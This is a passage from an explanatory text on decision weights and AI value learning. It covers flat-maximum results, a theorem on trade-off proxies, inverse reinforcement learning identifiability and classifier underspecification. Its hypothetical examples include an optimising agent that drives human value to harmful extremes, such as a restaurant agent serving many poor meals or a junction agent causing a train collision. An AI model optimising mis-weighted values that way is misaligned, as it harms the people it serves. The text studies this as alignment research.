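If the attributes are uncorrelated, the composites share 80% of their variance. At *r* = −0.93, the numerator is 0.035 and the denominator 0.276, so the shared variance is under 13%. The exact correlation for the circular frontier is 9π/4 − 8, or about −0.9314, which gives 12.4%. The equal-weight total barely changes along such a frontier, because a gain on one attribute nearly cancels the loss on the other. On a straight frontier, every option has the same equal-weight total.

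Ignoring the less important attribute may then be better than weighting both equally. At a correlation of −0.93, if the larger right weight is above 0.58, the more important attribute alone follows the right composite more closely than an equally weighted composite does. With uncorrelated attributes, that weight would have to exceed 0.71.

### The shape of the frontier

A choice can be good even when the correlation is low. On the circular frontier (*a* = 2), equal weights keep about 90% of the attainable value when the right weights are 0.75 and 0.25. If the analyst reverses the weights by mistake, the choice is (0.32, 0.95) instead of (0.95, 0.32) and keeps only 60% of the attainable value.

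On this frontier, the share kept is the cosine of the angle between the two sets of weights. The same rule held for an admissions committee's advantage over a random pick, because a large cloud of applicants with uncorrelated, normally distributed attributes has a roughly circular outer edge. Removing the dominated options therefore doesn't eliminate the flat maximum. If the frontier is well rounded, the loss from a small error in the weights still grows with the square of that error.

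The flat region shrinks as the frontier straightens. The table uses McClelland's formula for the value kept, again with right weights of 0.75 and 0.25. "One attribute only" means a weight of 1 on the more important attribute.

| Exponent *a* | Best even compromise | Equal weights | Reversed weights | One attribute only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (almost straight) | 0.53 on both | 71% | 33% | 100% |
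| 2 (circle) | 0.71 on both | 89% | 60% | 95% |
| 3 | 0.79 on both | 94% | 76% | 89% |
| 8 (almost square) | 0.92 on both | 98% | 92% | 80% |

At an exponent of 8, even reversed weights lose only 8%, because every sensible choice lies near the corner where both scores are high. At 1.1, the best option is close to one end of the frontier, and a small error around equal weights can move the choice to the other end. If the right weights are 0.6 and 0.4, equal weights lose 11%. Denver's frontier was like this second one. At the compromise bullet's level of stopping effectiveness, a straight line between the two extreme bullets gives a low-injury score of 0.72. The compromise bullet scores 0.86, only 0.14 above the line.

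McClelland concluded that large errors in the weights usually lose little value if analysts put the attributes in the right order of importance. On the circular frontier, when the right weight on an attribute is 0.25, any estimate between 0.1 and 0.4 keeps at least 95% of the value. On the almost straight frontier, analysts only need to know which attribute matters more, because putting all the weight on it loses less than 10% whatever the right weights are. In Denver, weights of 0.67 and 0.33 in the right order would have kept about 88% or more. But a city that got the order wrong, putting 0.6 on stopping effectiveness when the right weight was 0.4, would have kept only 64%.

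He found the same pattern in a problem with many attributes. The Automobile Club of Southern California had its own weights for eleven attributes of cars, and J. R. Newman compared them with equal weights on 24 cars. The car that ranked first under equal weights scored 59 by the club's weights, while the best car scored 68, a loss of 13%. Newman also tried weights that followed the club's order of importance, with 11 for the most important attribute, 10 for the next and so on. With these weights, the club's top car still ranked first, so there was no loss.

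With more attributes, the conflict between any two tends to be weaker, because a gain on one can be offset by small losses on several others. If every pair has the same correlation, it can be as low as −1 with two attributes but no lower than −0.14 with eight. Equal weights can still do worse as attributes are added. Suppose one attribute deserves 0.75 of the weight and the others share the rest equally. On the many-attribute version of the circular frontier, equal weights keep 89% of the value with two attributes, 65% with four and 47% with eight. They give the important attribute a half, a quarter and an eighth of the weight, respectively, so these losses come from spreading the weight over attributes that deserve little of it.

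Analysts can work out which curve applies to a particular decision. McClelland advised them to list the non-dominated options, choose a range of weights that might be right and a range they might use by mistake, and calculate the value kept for each pair of right and mistaken weights. For Denver, this takes three bullets and a few lines of arithmetic. A single average across all 80 bullets would have hidden the result.

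### An optimiser with the right attributes and the wrong trade-offs

Denver's analysts could choose only from existing bullets. A powerful AI system might search a much larger set of possibilities, including some its designers never considered. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) asked how badly such a system could do if it cared about all the right attributes but got the trade-offs between them wrong.

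In Cross and colleagues' model, each state of the world has a score on each of *n* attributes, and human value is *U*(*s*), where *s* is the list of scores. *U* is continuous and rises whenever any attribute rises with the others held fixed. The agent has its own function *V* with the same properties. Cross and colleagues call *V* a trade-off proxy because it can differ from *U* only in how much of one attribute makes up for a loss of another. The simplest example is a weighted sum with positive weights.

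The agent then optimises *V*. The model doesn't specify how, requiring only that as the agent's optimising power grows, the world becomes almost certain to end up in states where *V* is close to its maximum. A proxy is "η-catastrophic" if, in the limit, this process pushes expected human value down to η or lower, whatever the starting point and whichever such optimiser is used. The level η can be anywhere from the lowest possible human value to just below the highest, so an "η-catastrophic" proxy may be a disaster or may reduce human value by only a few per cent.

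The theorem is that, if the set of feasible scores is bounded, an η-catastrophic trade-off proxy exists exactly when some point on the Pareto frontier has a human value of η or less. So for any option on the frontier, however little people like it, some way of valuing the right attributes makes that option the agent's goal.

In one direction of the proof, an agent that cares about every attribute will not stop at a dominated point, since moving to a dominating point would raise *V*. It must end on the frontier, so it can bring human value down to η only if the frontier includes a point with human value that low.

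The other direction requires constructing a *V* that is highest at the chosen point. We can use the chosen option's scores as targets and judge every other option by its worst shortfall from them. Any other option must miss at least one target, because otherwise it would dominate the chosen one. Adding a tiny bonus for the total score makes *V* rise with every attribute. This is enough when the list of options is finite. When the options form a continuum, others can lie so close to the chosen one that the bonus changes the winner. Most of the proof in Cross and colleagues is about shaping *V* to prevent this.

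This freedom to choose *V* covers much more than mistaken weights. For example, an invented fourth bullet might score 0.6 for stopping effectiveness and 0.35 for low injury. None of the Denver three dominates it, but it lies below the straight line between the compromise and high-stopping bullets, so no weighted sum will ever select it. A city that judged each bullet by its worse score would select it, because its lower score, 0.35, beats the compromise bullet's 0.28 and the zeros of the other two. Weighted sums can reach only the parts of a frontier that bulge outwards, while the theorem's trade-off proxies can also reach the dents. A designer who knows that an agent uses a weighted sum can therefore rule out some of the theorem's bad outcomes, though on a rounded frontier extreme weights can still bring the agent close to either end.

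Cross and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an agent that manages a restaurant's ingredients budget and prepares its meals. The agent is trained to care about the number of meals it serves and about customer satisfaction, and it has accurate data on both. Better ingredients cost more, so it can serve many poor meals or fewer good ones. Every point on the curved edge of the feasible region is optimal for some trade-off proxy, including the point where the agent serves as many meals as possible and satisfaction is at its lowest. The agent still values satisfaction there, but not enough to serve fewer meals to raise it.

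The owners might not notice the problem at first. If the restaurant starts out wasting food, the agent can serve more meals and please customers more at the same time, and any positive weights will favour doing both. Denver's change from the standard bullet was an improvement of this kind. The trade-offs become visible only once the agent has made all the improvements that everyone wants and has to move along the frontier.

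Caring about the right attributes does rule out some failures. Elsewhere in the paper, Cross and colleagues suppose that training guarantees only that the agent's values agree with people's on most states. Their example is a railway junction with two switches and four possible settings, one of which makes two trains collide. People value the three other settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the collision at 0. An agent that agrees on the first three but values the collision at 1 has misjudged only a quarter of the states, and it will cause the collision. An agent that valued speed and safety but traded them off wrongly could not make this mistake, because the collision setting is worse on both than letting the two trains run straight on.

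The theorem assumes that human value depends on a known list of attributes, that the agent is sensitive to all of them, and that its optimising power grows without limit. The training guarantee is also weak in one respect, because it lets the agent trade one attribute for another at any rate. On the circular frontier with right weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the worst frontier point is worth 0.25, or 32% of the best. If the designers could also ensure that the agent used a weighted sum with the larger weight on the attribute that matters more, the agent would keep at least 89% of the best value.

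Complete disaster, in which optimisation drives human value to its lowest feasible level, can happen only if some option neither dominates nor is dominated by any other. Cross and colleagues draw a tilted rhombus in which people most want the top-left corner and least want the bottom-right one, while the agent prefers the reverse. They consider such shapes possible but not very natural, and say the same of the opposite extreme, a set of options on which no trade-off proxy does any harm.

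### When an attribute is missing

The trade-off theorem builds on earlier work about a different mistake, leaving at least one attribute that people care about out of an agent's proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved that if such a proxy is continuous and rises with every attribute it includes, and if the optimisation settles into a final state, then every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. The agent can keep moving resources from omitted attributes to included ones until there is nothing left to take. In their simulations, the proxy's value and people's value eventually diverged as the agent did this.

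A restaurant agent that counted only meals would therefore reduce satisfaction to its minimum every time, whatever function of meals it used. An agent that counted both meals and satisfaction might do so too, but only with particular trade-offs between them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also showed that the damage depends on how low the omitted attribute can fall. If its minimum is low enough, the loss from optimisation will exceed any given amount.

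Cross and colleagues report that the philosopher Neth (2026) found this work insightful but thought it considered too narrow a class of proxies, those that leave out attributes, which he called "subset proxies". A designer could also build a simple proxy for human values by including every attribute and simplifying how they combine, and Neth argued that this case deserved as much study. The trade-off theorem is partly a reply to him. It shows that including every attribute does not guarantee a good result, but not how often the result will be bad.

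A very small weight may be little better than none. On the circular frontier, an agent that gives zero weight to an attribute that should have a weight of 0.75 keeps 32% of the value. If it gives that attribute a weight of 0.05, it keeps 37%.

Giving a good a small weight rather than none matters much more when both people and the agent see diminishing returns. Suppose a unit of budget is split between two goods, and value is *x*₁^0.75 × *x*₂^0.25, so the total is worthless if either good is missing. The best split gives 0.75 to the first good. An agent with the same kind of function but equal exponents would keep 88% of the best split's value. With exponents of 0.05 and 0.95, it would give the first good 0.05 and keep 18%. If it left out the first good, it would spend nothing on it and keep none of the value. The frontier here is a straight line, so an agent maximizing a weighted sum with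 the wrong weights can jump from one end to the other. The multiplied form avoids this jump because each good becomes more valuable as it becomes scarce.

### Whether slightly wrong values lead to disaster

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the wider argument its name in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He held that if a powerful optimiser pursued a slightly altered version of human values, the future would probably contain almost nothing that people consider worthwhile. In one of his examples, a mind that shares every human value except the dislike of boredom might find the best experience and repeat it for ever. This example is closer to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result than to a mistaken weighting, because the mind gives variety no value at all. The example alone gives little reason to expect the same outcome from a mind that values variety a bit less than people do.

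In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace disputed the general claim. She argued that human values form a region rather than a single point, because people already differ in their values and would probably still differ after long reflection. If an AI system's values fell within that region, a person might have no more reason to fear them than a stranger's values. She also questioned whether complex values are hard to learn, comparing them to faces. A face without a nose looks monstrous, but machine-learning systems generate convincing faces even though nobody has written down exactly what a face is.

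The analogy supports the claim that a system can learn something complex from examples. It is weaker evidence about optimisation, because an image generator produces typical faces rather than searching for the face that scores highest by its own standard. A small error that does no harm in typical cases may do a great deal of harm in extreme ones.

In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Joe Carlsmith observed that if small differences in values are disastrous under strong optimisation, the argument applies to differences between people as well as to machines. A person who reflected on her values and then shaped the whole future by them could also produce a world that was nearly worthless by someone else's standards. Anyone who finds that implausible has a reason to doubt the fragility argument, at least for differences as small as those between people. Otherwise, there is reason to worry about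 concentrated power in human hands too.

The trade-off theorem gives Yudkowsky's side its first proof that bad outcomes are possible even when no attribute is missing. It does not answer Grace's question, which was how likely such outcomes are. Cross and colleagues say they have shown only that harmful proxies exist. Estimating how probable those proxies are would require a distribution over the value functions that training might produce. Cross and colleagues suggest starting from the evidence that machine-learning models tend towards simple functions, but the probability of a given function would then depend heavily on how simplicity is defined.

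A toy calculation shows how much the distribution matters. On the circular frontier, with right weights of 0.75 and 0.25, suppose training produces a weighted sum whose first weight is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The agent then keeps 79% of the attainable value on average and has a 17% chance of keeping less than half. If training reliably gets the order right, so that the first weight lies between 0.5 and 1, the average rises to 97%. On a straight frontier, if training doesn't guarantee the order, the agent loses nothing under half of the possible weights and two thirds of the attainable value under the other half. All of these agents care about both attributes, and the theorem applies to both frontiers.

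The disagreement therefore depends largely on how training distributes its errors, whether good compromises exist between the things people value, and how far the system pushes towards its own optimum. Designers may have most control over the last of these. Cross and colleagues recommend work on quantilizers, a design that Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer picks at random from some top fraction of the available actions, ranked by its own values, instead of always taking the best one. This loses some value when its weights are right, but makes it less likely to end at an extreme that only the wrong weights would favour.

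## A route planner with the right behaviour and the wrong weights

The trade-off theorem shows that harmful weightings exist, but not which weightings a learning procedure will produce. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) ran simulations in which they knew the right weights and could compare them with the ones an algorithm learned. In one simulation, some of the learned weights were far from the right ones, but the resulting route planner chose exactly the routes it should.

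### The Roadworld experiment

Roadworld is a simplified map of part of Shanghai, with 714 one-way road segments. A simulated driver starts on any segment and picks the next one at every junction until she reaches a fixed destination. Each segment adds fuel use, discomfort (higher on faster roads) and travel time, and keeping these low serves sustainability, comfort and efficiency respectively. The driver gives each value a weight, with the three weights summing to 1, and always takes the route with the lowest weighted total.

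Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues created ten drivers with different weights. Their algorithm first used comparisons between routes to learn, almost perfectly, how much each segment contributes to each value. It then used inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer a reward function from behaviour. The algorithm starts with a trial weighting and calculates how often a planner with those weights would use each segment. If the counts differ from the driver's, it adjusts the weights and tries again. It had the driver's choice at every segment on the map, so it was not short of data.

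For all ten drivers, the error in the counts fell to exactly zero in every repetition. From any starting point, the learned planner takes the driver's route, except where two routes score the same. The table gives six of the ten weightings, in the order sustainability, comfort, efficiency.

| Driver's weights | Learned weights (average of ten runs) | Random pairs judged the same way |
|---|---|---|
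| 0 / 0.33 / 0.67 | 0.148 / 0.405 / 0.447 | 95.0% |
| 0 / 0.67 / 0.33 | 0.127 / 0.695 / 0.178 | 98.3% |
| 0.67 / 0.33 / 0 | 0.541 / 0.318 / 0.141 | 97.8% |
| 0.33 / 0 / 0.67 | 0.409 / 0.017 / 0.574 | 98.1% |
| 0.33 / 0.33 / 0.33 | 0.335 / 0.351 / 0.314 | 98.3% |
| 0 / 0 / 1 | 0.012 / 0.011 / 0.977 | 99.2% |

The first driver doesn't care about fuel, but the planner that copies her gives it 15% of the weight and cuts the weight on time by a third. The last column comes from a separate check on 1,000 random pairs of trajectories, many of them routes that no sensible driver would take. For the first driver, the learned weights ranked one pair in twenty differently than her own do, even though they never led to a different route.

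Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues explain the errors by the correlation between fuel use and travel time. A residential street takes more of both than a primary road. Per unit of length, the correlation is only 0.32 across the six road types they tabulate, but longer segments increase fuel use, time and discomfort alike. Fuel use and time both tend to be low where discomfort is high (the correlations are −0.61 and −0.65). Moving weight from time to fuel therefore changes few routes, while moving it from either one to comfort changes more. Consistent with this, the learned comfort weight was off by at most 0.075, while the fuel weight was off by up to 0.148 and the time weight by up to 0.223.

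The drivers themselves were hard to tell apart, because on this map and for this destination, caring about fuel hardly changed the average trip. The driver with weights of 0 on fuel, 0.33 on discomfort and 0.67 on time averaged 6.798 units of fuel, 8.991 of discomfort and 4.819 of time. The driver with equal weights averaged 6.796, 8.993 and 4.819. By these averages, switching to the second driver's routes would raise the first driver's weighted total by only about 0.01%.

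### The weights that fit a choice

A driver's choice of route shows that, by her weights, no other available route was cheaper. Each rejected route therefore puts an inequality on the weights. In an example that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use, a route through the city centre costs 1.8 units of time and 2.0 of fuel, and the highway costs 2.1 of time and 1.2 of fuel. If *w* is the weight on efficiency and 1 − *w* the weight on sustainability, the highway is at least as good when

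2.1*w* + 1.2(1 − *w*) ≤ 1.8*w* + 2.0(1 − *w*),

which simplifies to *w* ≤ 0.73. Their driver cares twice as much about efficiency as about sustainability, so her *w* is 0.67 and she takes the highway. A driver who cared only about fuel would do the same.

Suppose that on another trip she takes a bypass that saves 0.6 units of time but burns 0.4 more units of fuel. This means that 0.6*w* ≥ 0.4(1 − *w*), so *w* is at least 0.40. The double lines mark the weights that fit her choices:

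```
Weight on efficiency  0       0.2     0.4     0.6     0.8     1
Chose the highway     ==============================...........
Chose the bypass      ................=========================
Fits both choices     ................==============...........
```

Watching her make the same two choices a thousand times would not narrow the range, and neither would most new choices. For example, if a third route saved 0.5 units of time for 0.1 units of fuel, any driver with a weight above 0.17 would take it. Only a choice with a break-even point between 0.40 and 0.73 would rule out some of the remaining weights.

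With three values, the possible weightings fill a triangle. Each inequality cuts the triangle along a straight line, and the weightings that satisfy all the inequalities form a polygon. For the first Roadworld driver, this polygon contains both her own weights and the learned ones. It also contains every weighting on the line between them, because a route that is cheapest under two weightings is cheapest under any average of the two. A planner with weights of 0.07, 0.37 and 0.56 would therefore choose the same routes. The algorithm stops adjusting once the counts match, so the weighting it returns depends partly on the weights it started with.

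Suppose a new road gives this driver a detour that saves four units of fuel, adds one unit of time and doesn't affect comfort.

| | Value of the fuel saved | Cost of the extra time | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's weights | 4 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 0.67 = 0.67 | Refuse |
| Learned weights | 4 × 0.148 = 0.592 | 1 × 0.447 = 0.447 | Accept |

The planner takes the detour, and the driver's regret is 0.67, or about 11% of the weighted cost of her average trip. Four units is more than half the fuel she uses on such a trip, but the decision depends only on the ratio of fuel saved to time added. If comfort is unaffected, the learned planner will accept any detour that saves more than about three units of fuel per unit of time, and the driver will refuse all of them. The planner's perfect record means only that no trade-off on the old map changed the best route to that destination.

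### Why the firefighters' weights came back

In the paper's other simulation, a firefighter in a burning high-rise balances two values, professionalism and proximity. Professionalism means following good practice, such as containing a fire only with the right equipment, and proximity means saving as many lives as possible even at great risk. The simulation has 1,200 possible situations and seven actions. The algorithm was tested on six weightings and recovered all of them almost exactly. For example, it estimated weights of 0.4 and 0.6 as 0.401 and 0.601.

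The firefighter simulation has no strong correlation like the one that hampered the algorithm in Roadworld, but its firefighters also choose partly at random, whereas Roadworld's drivers always take the best route. The probability that a firefighter chooses an action rises exponentially with the future reward they expect from it. This randomness helps the algorithm because it reveals how strongly a firefighter prefers one action to another.

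A simplified case counts only the immediate rewards of two actions in an intense fire (level 3 in the simulation) when the firefighter knows little about the building. Evacuating people scores 0.4 for professionalism and 1.0 for proximity, while containing the fire scores 0.8 and 0.2. If the weight on professionalism is *w* and the weight on proximity is 1 − *w*, the total reward for evacuation minus that for containment is 0.8 − 1.2*w*.

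| Weight on professionalism | Always takes the better action | Probability of evacuating if choices are noisy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Evacuate | 64% |
| 0.4 | Evacuate | 58% |
| 0.6 | Evacuate | 52% |
| 0.8 | Contain the fire | 46% |

An observer cannot distinguish the first three weights if the firefighter always takes the better action. If her choices are noisy, each weight gives a different probability of her choosing that action, and the observer can infer the weight from that probability.

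Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that noisy behaviour of this kind is consistent with far fewer reward functions than perfectly optimal behaviour is. If the Roadworld drivers had been noisy in the same way, we could in principle have recovered their weights despite the correlation between fuel and time, unless some combination of the three costs came to the same total on every route between the same two points.

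This depends on knowing the probabilities exactly. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues knew them because they gave the algorithm the firefighters' full policies. An observer who had to estimate them from a record of decisions would need a few hundred decisions in the same situation to distinguish 58% from 52%. She would also have to know what kind of noise to expect. Skalse and colleagues point out that with many other kinds of error, decisions would not reveal the strength of a preference.

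### Which rewards fit the same behaviour

The problem is as old as the algorithms. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described the full set of reward functions that make an observed policy optimal and found that it is usually large. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the condition for an agent that earns a reward in every state it reaches. A policy π is optimal if and only if, for every action *a*,

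(*P*_π − *P*_a)(*I* − γ*P*_π)⁻¹*R* ≥ 0.

Here *R* lists the reward of each state, *P*_π and *P*_a hold the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under action *a*, *I* is the identity matrix, and γ is the discount on future rewards. The product (*I* − γ*P*_π)⁻¹*R* is the total reward the agent can expect from each state if it keeps to the policy. The condition therefore means that the agent can never gain by taking action *a* once and then returning to the policy. These inequalities are linear in *R*, as the route inequalities were in *w*, so the rewards that satisfy them form a region with flat faces.

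A reward of zero everywhere always lies in this region, because it makes all policies equally good. Ng and Russell therefore suggested rules for picking one reward from the region, such as the one that makes the observed policy beat its alternatives by the widest margin. Amin and Singh tested a rule of this type on simulated agents in a maze of 100 squares, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With only one maze to learn from, even the best version's largest error on any square averaged more than 5.

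A wrong reward doesn't matter to someone who only wants to copy the behaviour. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that their algorithm performs nearly as well as the expert, as measured by the expert's own reward function, even if it never recovers that function. This is possible in Roadworld because a trip's value is a weighted sum of its fuel, discomfort and time, so two planners with the same three totals are worth the same to the driver whatever her weights are. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that most earlier work aimed to mimic good behaviour in the environments where it was observed, not to generalise to new tasks.

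Whether the remaining ambiguity matters for new tasks depends on its kind. Rescaling the rewards is harmless in every task, and so is the potential shaping described earlier, as long as the discount stays the same. Amin and Singh also count adding the same constant to every state's reward as harmless, which is true in their setting because the task never ends. It would not be true for a driver whose trip ends at her destination, because a large enough bonus for every segment would make driving in circles her best choice.

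Another change to the rewards leaves predictions intact only until the probabilities change. Suppose a turn leads to a clear road nine times in ten and to a traffic jam otherwise, and the driver's true rewards are −1 for the clear road and −11 for the jam. The average is −2, so a learner that assigns −2 to both outcomes will predict her behaviour perfectly. In a city where the jam occurs half the time, the true average falls to −6, but the learner's estimate stays at −2. Skalse and colleagues proved that wherever the new environment's probabilities differ from the old ones, a reward function that fitted the old behaviour perfectly can give an action any expected reward at all. The proof requires rewards that depend on where an action leads, so it does not apply if the reward is a fixed weighted sum of known costs, as in Roadworld. A Roadworld planner with the right weights could be used in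 another city without trouble.

Optimal behaviour also leaves the rejected options largely unranked. If an agent always chooses *a* over *b* and *c*, its choices don't show which it would take if *a* disappeared. Skalse and colleagues ordered sources of data by how much they leave open, and found the routes of an optimal agent more ambiguous than almost all the others. Direct comparisons between routes usually reveal more, which is consistent with the first driver and her planner disagreeing on 5% of random pairs. But a ranking doesn't show how strong the preferences are, so if a driver prefers route A to B and B to C, no one can tell whether she would rather have B for certain or an even chance of A or C.

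There is more ambiguity when an algorithm has to learn the separate values as well as their weights. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) let an expert label two options as incomparable when each is better in some respect. In their model, the probability of each label depends only on the sum of the differences between the options and on how unevenly they are spread. If one option is ahead by 3 on the first value and level on the other two, the model gives each label the same probability as if that option were behind by 1 on the first value and ahead by 2 on each of the other two. The option dominates its rival only in the first case, so a planner that learned the second version could get the Pareto frontier wrong before it assigned any weights.

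### When the driver makes mistakes

All of this assumes that the learner knows how the agent turns its values into choices. In the choice between the city centre and the highway, a driver might have a weight of 0.9 on efficiency but believe that the city route takes 2.4 units of time instead of 1.8. She takes the highway, and the learner concludes that her weight is at most 0.73, so the region no longer contains her true weight. Observing more trips won't correct this if she overestimates city traffic everywhere.

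Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a learner who knows nothing about an agent's rationality cannot rule out any reward function from behaviour alone. They split behaviour into a reward function and a decision rule, which turns the reward into actions and includes all the agent's biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some decision rule produces that behaviour from that reward function. Whatever a machine then does on the agent's behalf, some reward function consistent with the agent's behaviour will make the machine's regret at least half of the largest possible.

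Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Any explanation has to reproduce the behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest one for the behaviour itself. Some absurd explanations are barely longer than that. In one, the person wants nothing and just acts as she does. In another, she gets a reward of 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else. Armstrong and Mindermann expect a sensible account of her aims and biases to be longer than either. Simplicity also can't separate the sensible account from its opposite. Reversing both the reward and the decision rule turns a driver who wants to arrive early and plans well into one who wants to arrive late and plans badly. This takes only a few extra instructions, so the two accounts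 are about equally long.

The argument is partly informal, because a program's length depends on the language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann claim only that no reasonable language would favour that explanation. They conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about the reward or the decision rule, which observation alone can't supply. People seem to share such assumptions, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

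Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues made every driver in their simulation choose perfectly, which guaranteed that the polygon contained the right weights. With a real driver, the learner could ask how long she thinks the city route takes, but her answer would help only if the learner assumed that she was trying to tell the truth.

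## Classifiers that match on test data and differ in use

The designers of the Roadworld simulation chose the drivers' weights themselves, so they could check any estimate against the correct values. An engineer who trains an image classifier has no such reference and usually checks its accuracy on held-out images. D'Amour and colleagues used a simple method to look for other classifiers that did equally well on the test data: they trained the same network again with a different random seed. Much of the later research on underspecification starts from their 2020 study, which covered image recognition, medicine, language and genetics.

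One of its examples uses a standard epidemic model instead of a neural network. In this model, each infected person at first infects β others a day and stays infectious for *D* days on average. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/*D*, so one can estimate this difference from early case counts, but not β or *D* separately. The rate is 0.2 a day both when β = 0.3 and *D* = 10 and when β = 0.7 and *D* = 2. Yet the first epidemic would peak with 30% of the population infected at once, and the second with under 5%. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to early data, the forecast depended on which value of *D* the fitting procedure started from.

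### Fifty copies of one classifier

D'Amour and colleagues test a neural network by training it many times on the same data and changing only the seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the training examples. They confirm that the copies score about equally on held-out data, then give every copy the same stress tests, which are sets of cases that probe some behaviour the application needs. The stress-test scores have to differ between copies to show underspecification; a low average is not enough. They also check whether held-out accuracy predicts the differences and whether chance errors could explain them.

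For image recognition, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used network, on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. They also fine-tuned BiT, a larger network already trained on another 300 million images, on ImageNet 30 times, each time continuing its training from the same starting point. One stress test, ImageNet-C, uses corrupted versions of the held-out photographs, such as pixelated ones. Another, ObjectNet, shows familiar kinds of object in unusual settings. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in percentage points.

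| Test images | ResNet-50 accuracy | Spread | BiT accuracy | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 | 86.2% | 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 | 55.5% | 0.8 |
| Contrast changed | 9.1% | 0.8 | 46.2% | 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 | 51.5% | 0.8 |
| Brightness changed | 60.7% | 0.3 | 72.3% | 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 | 52.0% | 0.5 |

The accuracy of the fifty ResNet-50 copies varied about twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. If their accuracies are roughly normally distributed, the best and worst copies would be about 11 points apart on pixelated images and half a point apart on the ordinary test. Accuracy on the ordinary test had no detectable correlation with accuracy on the corrupted images, so it would not help an engineer find the better copies.

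The spread was much smaller for other changes, such as brightness. Pairs of ResNet-50 copies disagreed on 16% of ordinary images and 51% of ObjectNet images, but they also made three times as many errors on ObjectNet. On both sets, their disagreement rate was about two thirds of their error rate, so most of the extra disagreement on ObjectNet may reflect the harder images.

### What each kind of stress test can reveal

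ImageNet-C and ObjectNet are shifted evaluations, which change the whole test set in a known way and compare average scores. They show whether a model can still do a task after the change, but not why it fails. D'Amour and colleagues ran a test of this kind on ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The test photographs came from a type of camera that was missing from the training data. The copies' results varied more on the new camera than on the standard test, and the smaller number of images (287 against 3,712) does not fully explain the difference. Calibration, the match between predicted and actual risk, was nearly identical for two of the copies on the four familiar cameras but clearly different on the fifth. A clinic that referred every patient above a fixed predicted risk could therefore refer different patients depending on which copy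 it used.

A stratified evaluation scores groups within the same test set separately, which can expose a weakness that the overall average hides. Ten copies of a skin-condition classifier varied more in accuracy on some skin types than on the test set as a whole. Small groups give noisy scores, so the researchers shuffled the skin-type labels to see how much spread chance would produce. Chance easily explained the spread for three of the four types they checked, but less easily for type IV on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale (*p* = 0.03). With four checks, luck alone would produce at least one result that low about one time in nine, so this is weak evidence.

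A contrastive evaluation changes one thing in a case and compares the model's outputs before and after, which gives the most direct evidence of what information the model uses. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained the language model BERT on a large body of general text five times, then fine-tuned each version 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. They had each model compare "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and with "a man is walking", and did the same for other professions. On the standard test, all 100 models' ratings correlated with human ratings at between 0.87 and 0.90. But the correlation between the difference in a model's two ratings for a profession and the share of women who work in it ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

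On a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, accuracy ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%, while the correlation with women's share of each profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Changing the seed therefore changed the correlation about as much as changing the type of system, which had given a range of 0.31 to 0.55 in an earlier comparison.

The health-records case comes closest to a weighting of named considerations. The model uses hospital records to predict acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. It can rely on physiology, such as blood creatinine levels, or on hospital routine, such as the hour of a blood test. Routine is somewhat informative because patients who need closer monitoring often have extra tests outside the usual morning round. The researchers trained 15 copies, using five seeds for each of three network designs, and all scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on the standard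 measure of accuracy.

The researchers then shifted the recorded times in the test data and removed the blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Scores fell and varied more between copies of the model. The risk estimates changed far more in one copy than in another that differed only in its random seed. Many of these changes crossed the alarm threshold, and the two copies' decisions mostly flipped for different patients or at different times.

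### Data that mislead and data that do not decide

Some models fail because relying on the wrong feature improves their accuracy on the training data. Doctors sometimes mark a suspicious patch of skin with surgical ink, and in 2019 Winkler and colleagues reported that a skin-lesion classifier relied heavily on the ink. The mark records a doctor's judgment, which may draw on information that isn't in the photograph, so the classifier with the best held-out accuracy has to use it. If a clinic uses the classifier before a doctor examines the patient, there will be no ink. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure. They would expect every copy to share it, and more data of the same kind would reinforce it.

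The data did not determine how much the kidney model should rely on hospital routine, since a version trained without the time stamps scored just as well on held-out data. The designers could therefore rule out reliance on the time of day without lowering ordinary accuracy, whereas ignoring the ink would lower the skin classifier's score on its own test. This suggests that adding the constraint and checking whether held-out accuracy drops can distinguish the two kinds of failure.

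Retraining with new seeds is less conclusive. If the copies differ, the data were not enough to single out one of them. But if they all fail in the same way, the data may still fit other kinds of solution equally well, because a training procedure can favour one kind whatever the seed. D'Amour and colleagues therefore expected their method to underestimate the problem.

### Rivals that use different features

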